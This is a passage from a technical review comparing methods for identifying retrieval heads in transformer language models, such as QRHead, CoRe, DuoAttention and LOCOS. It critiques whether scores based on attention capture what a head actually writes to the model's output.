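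On Qwen2.5-7B the contrast was weaker. Masking the top 16 QRHeads did more damage than masking the top 16 token-matching heads, but the gap narrowed at 32 heads. So on that model QRHead ranked the important heads higher, while token matching placed some of them further down its list.

The needle test can't rule out that QRHeads are important for everything the model does, because masking such heads would also make it fail to find needles. But Zhang and colleagues have another kind of evidence that QRHeads deal with relevance in particular.

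#### Using the heads as a search engine

Each passage in a long input gets a score equal to the average attention it receives from the question in 16 chosen heads, minus the score it gets when the question is just "N/A". The passages are then ranked by score. On LongMemEval, the top results included 85.6% of the relevant passages with QRHeads from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 59.8% with 16 random heads. If the QRHeads were merely important for everything, there would be no particular reason for their attention to pick out the right passage.

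They used the same ranking tasks to find out how much of the improvement came from the new score and how much from the new data. In the table, "search" is the average nDCG@10 on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks. nDCG@10 is higher when relevant results are near the top of the first ten. "Chat" is the share of relevant passages found on LongMemEval.

| Score and detection data | Llama: search | Llama: chat | Qwen: search | Qwen: chat |
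|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token matching, needles | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| QRHead score, needles | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| QRHead score, web search questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| QRHead score, chat histories | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

Changing only the score and keeping the needles gives about half to four fifths of the best improvement in each column. The rest comes from using more realistic data. This is the clearest evidence that the token-matching rule itself is a problem, not just the artificial test usually used with it.

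The new rule drops the token match, adds up the attention, and measures it from the question instead of the answer, but the table doesn't show which of these changes helped. It also doesn't show whether the heads it favors contribute much to the model's answer. The search engine uses the heads' attention and discards their output, so attention is exactly what a detector should measure for that job. A head could be an excellent guide to the relevant passage while contributing little to the answer, and it would do just as well in this table.

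The selection is stable. Three separate samples of 128 web search questions produced lists that shared at least 50 of their top 64 heads, in both Llama and Qwen. On Llama, heads selected using 32,000-token inputs worked nearly as well on 128,000-token inputs as heads selected using the longer inputs.

### Attention to the wrong documents

A head that gives 0.30 of its attention to the relevant document scores well under QRHead, even if it gives 0.50 to an irrelevant one. In *Contrastive Retrieval Heads Improve Attention-Based Re-Ranking*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a detector to address this flaw. They call the heads it finds CoRe heads.

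They start from the same per-document attention as QRHead. Write s⁺ for the relevant document's share and s⁻ for the share of an irrelevant one. The score is then

score(h) = exp(s⁺/τ) / [exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)]

where the sum covers all the irrelevant documents and τ is a "temperature" that controls how sharply the score reacts to small differences. This is a softmax, like the one inside an attention head, and it plays the part of subtracting attention to irrelevant documents. Take one irrelevant document and τ = 0.1. The head with 0.30 on the right document and 0.50 on the wrong one scores 0.12. A head with 0.20 on the right document and 0.02 on the wrong one scores 0.86. QRHead would have preferred the first.

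To detect heads, Tran and colleagues used 1,000 web search questions, each with one correct passage and 49 wrong ones that a search system had found similar to the question. They put the correct passage in five different positions, which made 5,000 prompts per model, and kept the top 8 heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, none of these heads was among the top 8 token-matching heads, and 3 were among the top 8 QRHeads. On Mistral 7B, 2 were among the top 8 token-matching heads and 2 were among the top 8 QRHeads.

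CoRe and QRHead were run on the same questions, so comparing them isolates the scoring rule. On BEIR, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.1 with CoRe heads, 51.3 with QRHeads, 50.0 with token-matching heads and 50.2 with all heads together. The 0.8-point gain over QRHead is modest. For search with this model, selecting heads by token matching was no better than using all of them.

The most striking difference came on Quora, a task of finding duplicate questions, where many wrong answers look nearly right. Llama scored 82.3 with CoRe heads and 74.6 with QRHeads. Tran and colleagues take this as support for penalising attention to lookalikes, but their own test of the temperature, τ, weakens the point. Lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.01 or 0.001 reduced Llama's Quora score to 74.5, which erased the advantage over QRHeads. On Mistral, the score instead rose from 73.4 at τ = 0.1 to 85.2 at 0.001. The main comparison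 is fair because they chose each model's temperature on separate data, but the benefit evidently depends on using a temperature that suits the model.

CoRe heads also sit unexpectedly low in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, they cluster in layers 8 to 12 of 32, below both QRHeads and token-matching heads. Tran and colleagues could delete the last half of the layers and still rank documents about as well, but a full model needs those layers to turn what it has found into words. So although these heads may be very good at locating a passage, a list of eight of them leaves out the other components needed to produce an answer.

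### Exclusions that remain

The five detectors loosen the token-matching rule in different places:

| Detector | Counts attention to neighbouring words? | Can credit heads when the answer is reworded? | Counts heads active before the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token matching | no | no | no |
| *RazorAttention* | no | no, it needs repeated tokens | yes |
| HeadKV | yes, within the answer | in principle, but its needles supply the answer's words | no |
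| *CompressKV* | yes, within the answer | no | no |
| QRHead | yes, across the document | yes | yes, but only from the question |
| CoRe | yes, across the document | yes | yes, but only from the question |

QRHead and CoRe measure attention only while the model reads the prompt, so they can miss a head that becomes active only once the model starts to write. *PeekKV* (2026), which presents another memory-saving method, tested an approach that decides how much memory each head gets from its attention during reading. That approach identified the important heads less accurately than Fu et al.'s fixed scores, which *PeekKV* explains by noting that reading and generating can use different heads. This suggests that a thorough search would measure attention at both stages, though it doesn't refute QRHead, which averages over many examples instead of judging each prompt separately.

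QRHead partly solves the problem of detecting two-stage retrieval, in which one head copies a fact from the document into the question and a later head reads it from there. QRHead can find the first head, but the second never attends to the document, so HeadKV, CompressKV, QRHead and CoRe don't count this step toward its score.

Four of the five also assume there is a particular passage to find. *SGD-KV* (2026) argues that searches for specialised heads, including Fu et al.'s, have relied on retrieval tests and so overlook heads that combine information from a whole text. It selects heads with a summarisation task instead. When a model summarises a report, there may be no single relevant document over which to add up the attention.

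Gema and colleagues complain more broadly that existing detectors all evaluate heads on literal copying tasks. This is true of *RazorAttention* and *CompressKV*, and mostly true of HeadKV, but not of QRHead or CoRe, whose detection questions require no copying. The researchers' other complaint, that two heads with the same attention get the same score even if their outputs are entirely different, applies to all five.

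## Two heads with the same attention and different outputs

Gema and colleagues object that scores based on attention alone can't distinguish two heads with the same attention and different outputs. They give a series of short proofs meant to show that any such score has this flaw. The central proof is sound, but another misdescribes the heads that copy, an error that matters for judging when attention is reliable.

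### Logit contribution

Say the model is about to produce the answer token y, and write u for that token's row of the unembedding matrix. From position j, a head adds α_j · W_O v_j to the residual stream. Its logit contribution from that position is the dot product of this vector with u:

φ_j = α_j · uᵀW_O v_j

As before, this is only an estimate of the head's direct effect.

To separate reading from writing, Gema and colleagues split W_O v_j into a part that points along u and a part at right angles to it:

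W_O v_j = c_j · u + w_j⊥, where c_j = uᵀW_O v_j / ‖u‖²

The dot product of u with the right-angled part is zero, so that part has no direct effect on the answer's logit, however long it is. This leaves

φ_j = ‖u‖² · α_j · c_j

The attention weight α_j measures how much the head reads from position j, and c_j measures how far its output from that position points toward the answer. The head raises the answer's logit if c_j is positive and lowers it if c_j is negative.

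As a two-dimensional example, let u be (2, 0) and let the head's output before weighting be (3, 4). The component of that output along u is (3, 0), which is 1.5 times u, so c_j is 1.5. The squared length of u is 4, so with an attention weight of 0.5 the contribution is 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.

The factor ‖u‖² is the same for every head at a given step, so it doesn't change how the heads rank at that step. But it affects averages over many answers, because answers whose tokens have longer vectors count for more.

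### Head A and head B

To illustrate the problem, Gema and colleagues use a needle about the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is the name "Yuki". Two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the model is about to write "Yuki".

| | Attention to "Eiffel Tower" (α) | Contribution to the logit of "Yuki" (φ) | Contribution per unit of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | about 0 | about 0 |
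| Head B | 0.08 | 1.3 | 16.25 |

Head A attends almost four times as strongly as Head B, but its output is at right angles to the direction for "Yuki". Head B adds 1.3 to the logit for "Yuki", which would multiply that token's odds against any other token by about 3.7 if nothing else changed. These numbers are illustrative and don't measure how often this happens.

Gema and colleagues write that attention-based methods would select head A, but this depends on the method. Summing attention over the whole needle would rank A above B. Token matching would select neither head, because "Eiffel Tower" is not "Yuki". CompressKV and HeadKV would also select neither if the labelled answer were just the name. None of these methods would rank B above A.

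Head B reads "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki". Gema and colleagues explain this as a transformation by the head's OV circuit, but there is a simpler possibility. If the name comes earlier in the sentence, another head may already have copied it into the state at "Tower", and head B could be an ordinary copying head that picks it up from there. We can't tell the two explanations apart from c_j, because it combines the information stored at a position with what the head does to it. Detection doesn't require telling them apart, since φ is large in both cases, but a large φ doesn't show that the head itself connected the tower to the name.

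### Why a better formula can't help

An attention-based detector computes a score from a head's attention weights, the tokens, and labels for the relevant passage. It doesn't use the output matrix W_O.

Suppose two heads in the same layer have identical attention weights and value vectors, but the second head's output matrix is the first one's multiplied by −1. Each c_j then has the opposite sign in the second head, so if the first head adds 1.3 to the answer's logit, the second subtracts 1.3. Any function of the attention weights, such as a maximum, sum, average or softmax, gives both heads the same score.

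Gema and colleagues prove this for HeadKV and *CompressKV*, and the same reasoning applies to token matching, *RazorAttention*, QRHead and CoRe. Token matching also uses the generated token, which depends on every head's output. But within a single run, that token is the same for every head, so it can't distinguish the two heads either.

The proof doesn't show that trained models contain many such pairs. Training might produce heads whose attention and output are correlated, so that a head that attends to names nearly always writes names. Attention would then be a good proxy for output, even though a counterexample is easy to construct.

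### When token matching is safe

Gema and colleagues also work out when token matching agrees with logit contribution. They need three conditions:

1. The head copies. Its output from position j, before weighting, is approximately the unembedding vector of the token x_j at that position.
2. The unembedding vectors of different tokens are nearly at right angles to each other.
3. The head's attention is concentrated on a single position, j*.

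Condition 1 lets us replace W_O v_j with the vector for x_j, so c_j measures how similar that vector is to u. By condition 2, c_j is about 1 if x_j is the answer token and about 0 if it is any other token. The head's contribution from the needle is therefore about ‖u‖² times its attention to copies of the answer token there. By condition 3, only j* matters, so the contribution is about ‖u‖² · α_j* if j* lies in the needle and holds the answer token, and about 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues give a head credit in the first case.

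This helps explain why token matching works well on ordinary needle tests. When a head copies the token it attends to, checking that token is an easy way to check the head's output.

The agreement is only approximate. A head with 0.60 of its attention on "day" in an essay and 0.01 on "day" in the needle gets no credit, although it contributes slightly from the needle. Condition 1 has to hold for the length of the output as well as its direction. If one head writes the same token twice as strongly as another, it contributes twice as much, but token matching gives each head one credit. Condition 2 is doubtful for close variants of a word, such as "sandwich" with and without a space in front, because a head that copies one variant may also raise the other.

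Only condition 1 concerns what the head writes. Gema and colleagues argue that this condition fails in non-literal retrieval, where the attended token differs from the answer.

### A mistake about copying heads

Another proof concerns attention sums. If c_j has the same value c at every position, then φ_j is proportional to α_j, and the head's contribution from the needle is ‖u‖² · c times its total attention to the needle. The algebra is correct, but Gema and colleagues then call this constant output "the defining property of a literal-copy head", which contradicts their own conditions for token matching. Under those conditions, a copying head has a c_j of about 1 at the answer token and about 0 everywhere else.

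The table compares a copying head with a constant-output head just before the model writes "sandwich". The last two columns show each head's total contribution from all positions, divided by ‖u‖², assuming "sandwich" appears once in the text.

| Attention to "sandwich" | Copying head | Head with c = 0.5 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Attention weights sum to 1, so the constant-output head adds the same total wherever it attends. It would raise "sandwich" just as much by attending to the first token of the input as by attending to the needle. The proof therefore applies to heads whose effect on the answer doesn't depend on where they attend, whereas a retrieval head's effect does.

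The explanation after the proof gives a better version, which says that a copying head has the same c_j at every position that holds the answer token. This is true, but it only justifies summing attention to the answer token, not to the whole needle. For example, a head might put 0.15 of its attention on each of six needle words, one of which is the next word of the answer. Its attention to the needle is then 0.90, but if it is a copying head, only 0.15 of that raises the right word's score.

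The constant c can also differ from head to head. A head with 0.5 of its attention on the needle and a c of 0.1 contributes 0.05 from the needle, while a head with 0.2 of its attention there and a c of 1 contributes 0.2 in the same units. An attention sum would rank the first head above the second, even though the second contributes more and both satisfy the condition.

This weakens the claim that attention-based scoring is a special case of Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), the detector that Gema and colleagues build on φ. It also means that a sum over the whole needle can mislead even when the task is plain copying. It does not affect the proof that heads with equal attention must get equal scores.

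### Heads that write something other than what they read

Interpretability researchers have described several kinds of heads in trained models whose output differs from the token they attend to. The researchers weren't studying retrieval from long texts, so the last column of this table is an inference from what the heads do.

| Kind of head | Attends to | Effect on the output | Token matching would |
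|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | "Monday" | raises "Tuesday" | miss it |
| Copy suppression | a word the model is about to repeat | lowers that word | wrongly credit it |
| Semantic induction | "pen" | raises "writing" | miss it |
| Concept induction | the last token of a word | raises the word, or its translation | miss it in translation and at the start of long words |

#### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". Their test does not use attention. They take the vector for "Monday", pass it through the model's first MLP and then through the head's value and output matrices, and check which day gets the highest logit. They repeat this for eight sets of tokens, including months, letters and numbers up to 200. A head qualifies if the correct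 successor gets the highest logit for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2.

They then studied the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B in ordinary text. In 128 passages, they picked out the places where removing this head's direct effect lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head's. In those places, the head most often found a successor. It also completed acronyms and chose larger numbers, but it almost never copied.

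Suppose the needle is "The inspection took place on Monday", and the question asks for the day after the inspection. A successor head could attend to "Monday" and produce "Tuesday". Summing attention over the needle would count this head's contribution, but token matching would miss it because the attended token differs from the output.

Attention is also a poor way to find these heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened three small models for heads that attend strongly to the latest item in a sequence. All three models continued the sequences correctly 76% to 81% of the time. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the top candidates gave that item at least 78% of their attention. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave it only 7% and gave 91% to the token before. The paper concludes that Pythia's mechanism has a different structure, but the screen may have picked the wrong head,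 because it checked only attention.

#### Copy suppression

The most awkward case for token matching is a head that attends to the right word but lowers its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one such head in GPT-2 Small, head 7 in layer 10. When earlier layers predict a word that already appeared in the text, this head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which raises the probability of "war".

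They checked both circuits across the model's vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, a head state that predicts the token matches that token's key better than any other key. For 84.7%, attending to the token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. These figures come from the weights, with one idealised token at each position, but the pattern also held in real text. When the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten it suppressed most in 78% of cases.

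A test sentence shows how token matching could give such a head credit. John and Mary go to a store, Mary hands over a bottle of milk, and the sentence stops just before the recipient's name, so the model should continue with "John". Several heads copy the name into the output. In response, the suppression heads attend to "John" and make it less likely, but not by enough to change the model's answer. If "John" has their largest attention weight when the model writes it, token matching gives them full credit even though they made that answer less likely. In the formula, α_j is large and c_j is negative.

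*RazorAttention* could make the same mistake. Olsson and colleagues found heads that attend where an induction head would but lower the logit of the token they attend to. McDougall and colleagues report that, across models, heads that do this strongly also tend to be strong copy suppressors. An induction score based only on attention can't distinguish these heads from real induction heads.

Copy suppression can also make an ablation test understate how much the copying heads contribute. When the researchers disabled the three main heads that copy the name, the suppression heads had less copying to counteract, so they suppressed the name less. This accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

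It isn't clear how often copy suppressors appear on lists of retrieval heads. McDougall and colleagues also found signs of them in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs in Pythia models. These models are all old and small by current standards.

#### Semantic induction heads

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, look for heads that connect related words. In their example, a head attends to "pen" and boosts "writing" in the output, which is what a pen is for. Like Olsson and colleagues, they test both attention and output. The head must give "pen" more than 2.2 times as much attention as any other token. They then measure the related word's share of the total boost that the head gives to words already in the text.

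In InternLM2-1.8B, between 5 and 15 of the 384 heads were found for each of seven relations, such as "part of" and "used for". Token matching would miss such a head when the model writes the related word, because the head attends to a different word from the one written.

The evidence is weaker than for the other kinds. Ren and colleagues didn't disable any of the heads, and they studied only models with one to two billion parameters. Their printed formula also computes the head's output from the current token instead of the token the head attends to. If that isn't just a notation error, their measurements don't show that the boost comes from the attended word.

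#### Concept induction heads

The causal evidence is better for the heads that copy whole words as units of meaning, because Feucht and colleagues identified them by their effect on the output. They built prompts in which a word of several tokens was about to repeat. Just before the word began, they patched each head's activation from a normal prompt into a scrambled one and measured how much the probability of the word's second token rose. A head that raises the second token's probability this early is probably carrying the whole word.

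Concept induction heads tend to attend to the end of a word. For example, "windowpane" splits into "window", "p" and "ane". When Llama-2-7B is about to copy the word, token-level induction heads attend to "window", while concept induction heads attend to "ane". Token matching therefore gives the concept heads no credit when the model copies "window", although it could give them some when the model copies "ane" or a single-token word. *CompressKV* would credit them at every step because "ane" is part of the answer. Adding up attention can therefore fix the problem for verbatim copying without measuring output.

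Translation is a harder case. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had carried the meaning while the rest of the model determined the language. No token match is possible here, and a sum over the answer's own words would also fail if the text contained only the Spanish word.

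Disabling concept heads also reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but the model could still copy nonsense tokens. So these heads matter for tasks where token matching helps least.

The same study contains some of the best evidence for using attention to find these heads. In Llama-2-7B, a head's effect on copying whole words correlated at 0.44 with its attention to the words' last tokens, and its effect on token-level copying correlated at 0.63 with its attention to the next token. The correlations were significant in all four models studied. Attention can therefore help find both kinds of head if the researcher knows which position to check. But a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between heads, so a list based on attention would still include many wrong heads.

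### The older dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating what attention weights can explain well before anyone looked for retrieval heads. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied smaller networks that classify texts such as film reviews. For each text, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found them. They concluded that the original weights couldn't be the explanation for the prediction, because very different weights would have led to almost the same one.

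Their experiment changed the attention and kept the rest of the network fixed, whereas the two-head argument keeps the attention fixed and changes the output. The constant-output head shows one mechanism that can produce their result. If every position supplies the same information about the answer, no change in the attention affects the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. They objected in particular that the search chose new attention weights for every text, independently of the parameters that compute them, which a trained model cannot do. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that they also found that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. The survey advises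 great care in drawing conclusions from attention, but accepts that attention can help to diagnose a model that is focusing on the wrong part of its input.

A similar objection applies to the two-head argument, since the head with the reversed output matrix is just as artificial. Successor and copy-suppression heads therefore matter to the argument, because they occur in trained models and their attention is misleading about what they write.

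As a compromise, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector that a head adds from each position, written here as ‖α_j · W_O v_j‖. Feucht and colleagues use a simpler version, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector corrects for attention to default positions. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.4 to a needle word whose value vector has length 1. The products are 0.06 and 0.4. After rescaling them to sum to 1, the first token has a weight of 0.13 and the needle word has a weight of 0.87.

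But a vector's length doesn't depend on its direction. Multiplying W_O by −1 turns a head that promotes the answer into one that suppresses it, yet leaves every length, and therefore the score, unchanged. Head A could even score higher than head B, because its output can be long while at right angles to "Yuki". Telling these heads apart requires choosing a token and measuring whether each head's output points toward it.

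## Earlier methods that did measure a head's output

Between 2022 and 2025, at least four groups studying how models use a text measured what heads write, and two of them used the results to identify what they called retrieval heads. Gema and colleagues write that "no prior retrieval-head detector makes this distinction" between where a head reads and what it writes. That is true of token matching and the five attention-based rules that followed it, but not of the methods those two groups used.

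### Name mover heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that stop just before a recipient's name, the kind McDougall and colleagues later used. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The model preferred the right name to the other one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the researchers wanted to know which of its 144 heads were responsible.

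The researchers first measured the heads' output rather than their attention. For each sentence, they made a second version with three unrelated names, ran the model on both, and copied one head's output from the second run into the first. The copied output could affect the logits directly or through MLPs, but not through other attention heads. If the logit for "Mary" fell relative to the logit for "John", the head had been helping to produce "Mary". This technique, called path patching, identified three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they named name mover heads.

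Wang and colleagues looked at attention only after this. On average, the name movers gave the correct name 0.59 of their attention. The more attention they gave a name, the further their output pointed toward that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues measured this by taking the dot product of the head's whole output with the name's row of the unembedding matrix. This is the logit contribution φ summed over all positions, so the quantity behind LOCOS was already in use in 2022.

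Another test did not use attention. It took the state at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. The name was there in more than 95% of cases for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Gould and colleagues' test for successor heads, a year later, follows nearly the same steps.

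Two other heads attended to names as the name movers did but wrote in the opposite direction. One of them, head 7 in layer 10, is the copy suppressor that McDougall and colleagues later studied. Classifying the heads by attention alone would have put all five in one group.

The study also shows the limits of looking for heads that write the answer. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend mainly to the second "John", and their output steers the name movers' attention away from that name. They strongly affect the result, but they act through the name movers' queries, so measuring direct logit contributions would largely miss them. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A correct but incomplete list of heads can therefore look unimportant under ablation.

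This work can only loosely be called a retrieval-head detector, because the term didn't exist yet, the inputs were a sentence long, and the answer was always a name to copy. But it was fairly well known. Gema and colleagues cite it for its ablation and patching methods, though not as a precedent for their score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a benchmark, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 lists name mover heads by layer and number.

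### DuoAttention

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) classes a head as a retrieval head if limiting its attention to the first and most recent tokens significantly changes the model's output. Two of the researchers, Guangxuan Xiao and Yao Fu, had also worked on the token-matching score, released six months earlier.

They reject detectors based on attention alone because these do not account for how cutting a head's memory affects the model's final output, what the value vectors contribute, or how much attention patterns vary between layers and heads. The second reason is a brief version of the objection Gema and colleagues made in 2026.

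Their method gives each head a gate, g, between 0 and 1, which mixes two versions of the head's output:

output = g · (output with full attention) + (1 − g) · (output from first and recent tokens only)

All gates start at 1. The researchers insert ten random 32-word passkeys into a long text, ask the model to repeat them, and adjust the gates while leaving the model's own weights alone. The adjustment minimises

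loss = (squared change in the final states at the passkey tokens) + 0.05 · (sum of the gates)

The first term keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and the second pushes every gate toward 0. Suppose the first term increases with the square of how far a head's gate is closed, and fully closing the gate adds 0.20. The gate then settles at about 0.88. If fully closing the gate added only 0.01, it would go to 0.

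So if a head attends to the passkey but adds almost nothing to the residual stream, its gate closes, even though an attention sum would rank the head highly. But DuoAttention measures the size of a change, not whether the change favours the answer. A copy suppressor also affects the final state, so its gate can stay open, as can the gate of head A in the "Yuki" example if its output is long enough. Because DuoAttention measures the change at the end of the network, it does include effects that pass through later heads and MLPs, which φ leaves out.

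When several heads share keys and values, DuoAttention scores them together with one gate, so Llama-3-8B has 8 gates per layer for 32 heads. The number of retrieval heads is also a setting. Xiao and colleagues chose to keep 25% of heads in a Llama 2 model and 50% of the shared groups in a Llama 3 model, far more than pass the token-matching threshold.

*DuoAttention* compared its gates with attention profiling of the kind used in *RazorAttention*, running both on the same passkey data. When Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 was tested with an 8-word passkey at 100 depths in a 30,000-word text, the gates preserved accuracy much better. This is some evidence for measuring output, but the two methods differ in other ways too. Training adjusts all the gates together under the same restriction that the test applies, whereas attention profiling scores each head separately. Repeating a passkey is also a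 very literal form of retrieval. The compressed models did well on a broad set of natural long-text tasks, but those results don't separate literal from non-literal questions.

DuoAttention measures the OV circuit as well as the QK circuit, because its gate mixes outputs that already include the value vectors and its loss compares the model's final states. Gema and colleagues mistakenly list it among methods that measure only the QK circuit.

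### ReDeEP

A model can be given the right document and still contradict it. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for such hallucinations that depends partly on finding heads that copy.

Sun and colleagues find copying heads from the weights alone. Multiplying the embedding matrix, a head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry measures how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. In a copying head, the large positive entries lie on the diagonal, where attending to "Paris" raises the logit of "Paris". Elhage and colleagues had proposed measuring copying by the table's eigenvalues, which takes a lot of computation in large models. Sun and colleagues instead estimate copying from the sum of the diagonal, with a correction based on the off-diagonal entries.

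Unlike attention-based detection, this score measures what a head would write if it attended to a token, regardless of whether it ever does. It needs no answer, needle or input text, but it can only find heads that write the same token they attend to. A successor head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" has its large entries off the diagonal, so this score would miss it, as token matching does. The ranking also uses the absolute value of the diagonal sum, so a strong copy suppressor scores as high as a strong copier on that part of the score.

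A second score estimates whether the model uses the tokens a head attends to. It compares the final-layer state of the token that the model is generating with the average final-layer state of the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this score was higher for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones in 1,006 of 1,024 heads. The gap tended to be larger in heads with higher copying scores (correlation 0.41). Adding noise to the attention of the top 32 copying heads also reduced the likelihood of truthful answers more than adding it to other heads in the same layers.

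The most useful result for assessing attention is in an appendix, where GPT-4o judged that the heads had attended to the right part of the document in 77.5% of hallucinated cases. The researchers suggest that copy suppression may be the cause, but they didn't test this. The heads may also have written the right information, which later layers then lost. In that case, measuring the heads' output would not reveal the problem either.

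The finished detector combines the copying heads' second score with a measure of how much stored knowledge the MLPs add. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of hand-labelled answers, it had a 74.6% chance of ranking a hallucinated answer from Llama-2-7B above a truthful one, compared with 72.9% for the best competing method. RAGTruth includes news summaries and descriptions of data, so the task involves more than literal copying. But the result depends on both the heads and the MLPs, so it doesn't show how well the copying heads alone handle rewording.

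Gema and colleagues discuss this work. They say their method differs because it scores individual heads position by position, contrasts the needle with other text, and aims to identify retrieval heads. The copying score also rates individual heads, but the other differences are real.

### The Atlas of In-Context Learning

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent. Its method starts from the logit of the answer token and works backward through the model, dividing credit for the logit at each layer among the components that contributed to it. A head's relevance is the positive credit that reaches its output, so a head that attends to the answer without affecting the logit gets little or no relevance.

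They then compare two conditions. In the open-book condition, the model gets a passage with a false answer, such as one in which the singer Carrie Underwood succeeds Louis XIII and expands the palace of Versailles. It has to read the passage to give that answer. In the closed-book condition there is no passage, and the model has to recall Louis XIV. A head's score is

D(h) = average relevance to the false answer, with the passage − average relevance to the true answer, without it

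The 100 heads with the highest scores are "in-context heads", which use the text, and the 100 with the lowest are "parametric heads", which recall stored facts.

The method separates promoting heads from suppressing ones imperfectly because it discards the negative credit for each number in a head's output vector before adding up the credits. If two numbers have credits of +3 and −1, the head scores 3 instead of 2. A suppressing head with the opposite credits, −3 and +1, scores 1 instead of −2, which is lower than the promoting head's score but still positive.

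In Llama-3.1-8B, masking 20 in-context heads reduced correct answers about as much as masking 100 heads from a token-matching list. Masking random heads made little difference. The in-context heads were identified on one question-answering dataset and also mattered on a second. Gema and colleagues offered the same kind of evidence against token matching the following year.

But masking in-context heads also hurt closed-book answers, where there was no passage to read, so some of the damage had nothing to do with retrieval. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain that some in-context heads process the question. They therefore define two narrower groups, using the credit that flows back through a head's attention weights. Task heads are credited for attention to the question, and retrieval heads for attention to the answer in the passage. The comparison with token matching used the mixed list of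 in-context heads, so it shows that those heads matter more for answering questions, but not that they are a better set of retrieval heads.

The narrower groups did behave as expected. The researchers recorded the outputs of 40 task heads on a question about one person, then inserted them while Llama processed a different person's biography with no question attached. Llama answered the missing question 95% of the time, compared with 18% when they used random heads. To test retrieval heads, they hid a poem's title in a biography and raised the attention of 40 retrieval heads to it. Llama then copied the title 93% of the time, compared with 16% for random heads.

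They also used a score very close to the LOCOS formula to trace where an answer came from. They measured how strongly each retrieval head's output pointed toward the answer token, then multiplied this by the head's attention to each position. Summed over all the heads, the score was highest at the right token in 84% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. This score spreads the head's total output over positions according to attention, while φ uses the value vector at each position. They calculated it only after choosing the heads, so it played no part in the ranking. Gema and colleagues don't cite this study.

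None of its retrieval tests was designed to be non-literal. The answers appear word for word in the passages, and the questions were not chosen to avoid the passages' wording, as NoLiMa's were. A small translation experiment involved rewording, but it looked only for task heads. The task heads found with question answering didn't work for translation, and a new search found 15 that did.

### What was new in 2026

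| Method | Scores single heads? | Needs an answer token? | Separates the needle from other text? | Tested on non-literal questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover tests, Wang and colleagues | yes | yes | no, it compares two names | no |
| DuoAttention, Xiao and colleagues | only if heads don't share keys and values | needs the answer's position, not its logit | no, it separates distant text from first and recent tokens | not separately |
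| ReDeEP's copying score, Sun and colleagues | yes | no | no, it uses no text | not separately |
| Atlas, Kahardipraja and colleagues | yes | yes | partly, by removing the passage and by locating the answer in it | no |
| LOCOS, Gema and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The novelty claim is false as written. DuoAttention and the Atlas both take output into account when identifying retrieval heads, and each includes a comparison in which attention-based selection does worse. Measuring a head's output against the answer's unembedding vector had also been done before.

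LOCOS adds a way to tie that output to a place in the text. It sums φ over the needle and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. A head that raises "Yuki" by the same amount from every position therefore scores zero, though it would look useful if φ were summed over the whole input. LOCOS is also the only one of the five methods whose developers chose and tested heads on questions written to avoid the needle's wording.

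The other addition is the attention-only control, which keeps the LOCOS formula but replaces φ with the attention weight, so the only difference is whether the score measures attention or output. DuoAttention and the Atlas changed several things at once when they moved away from attention, so their better results can't show how much of the improvement came from measuring output.

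## A test on six models with non-literal questions

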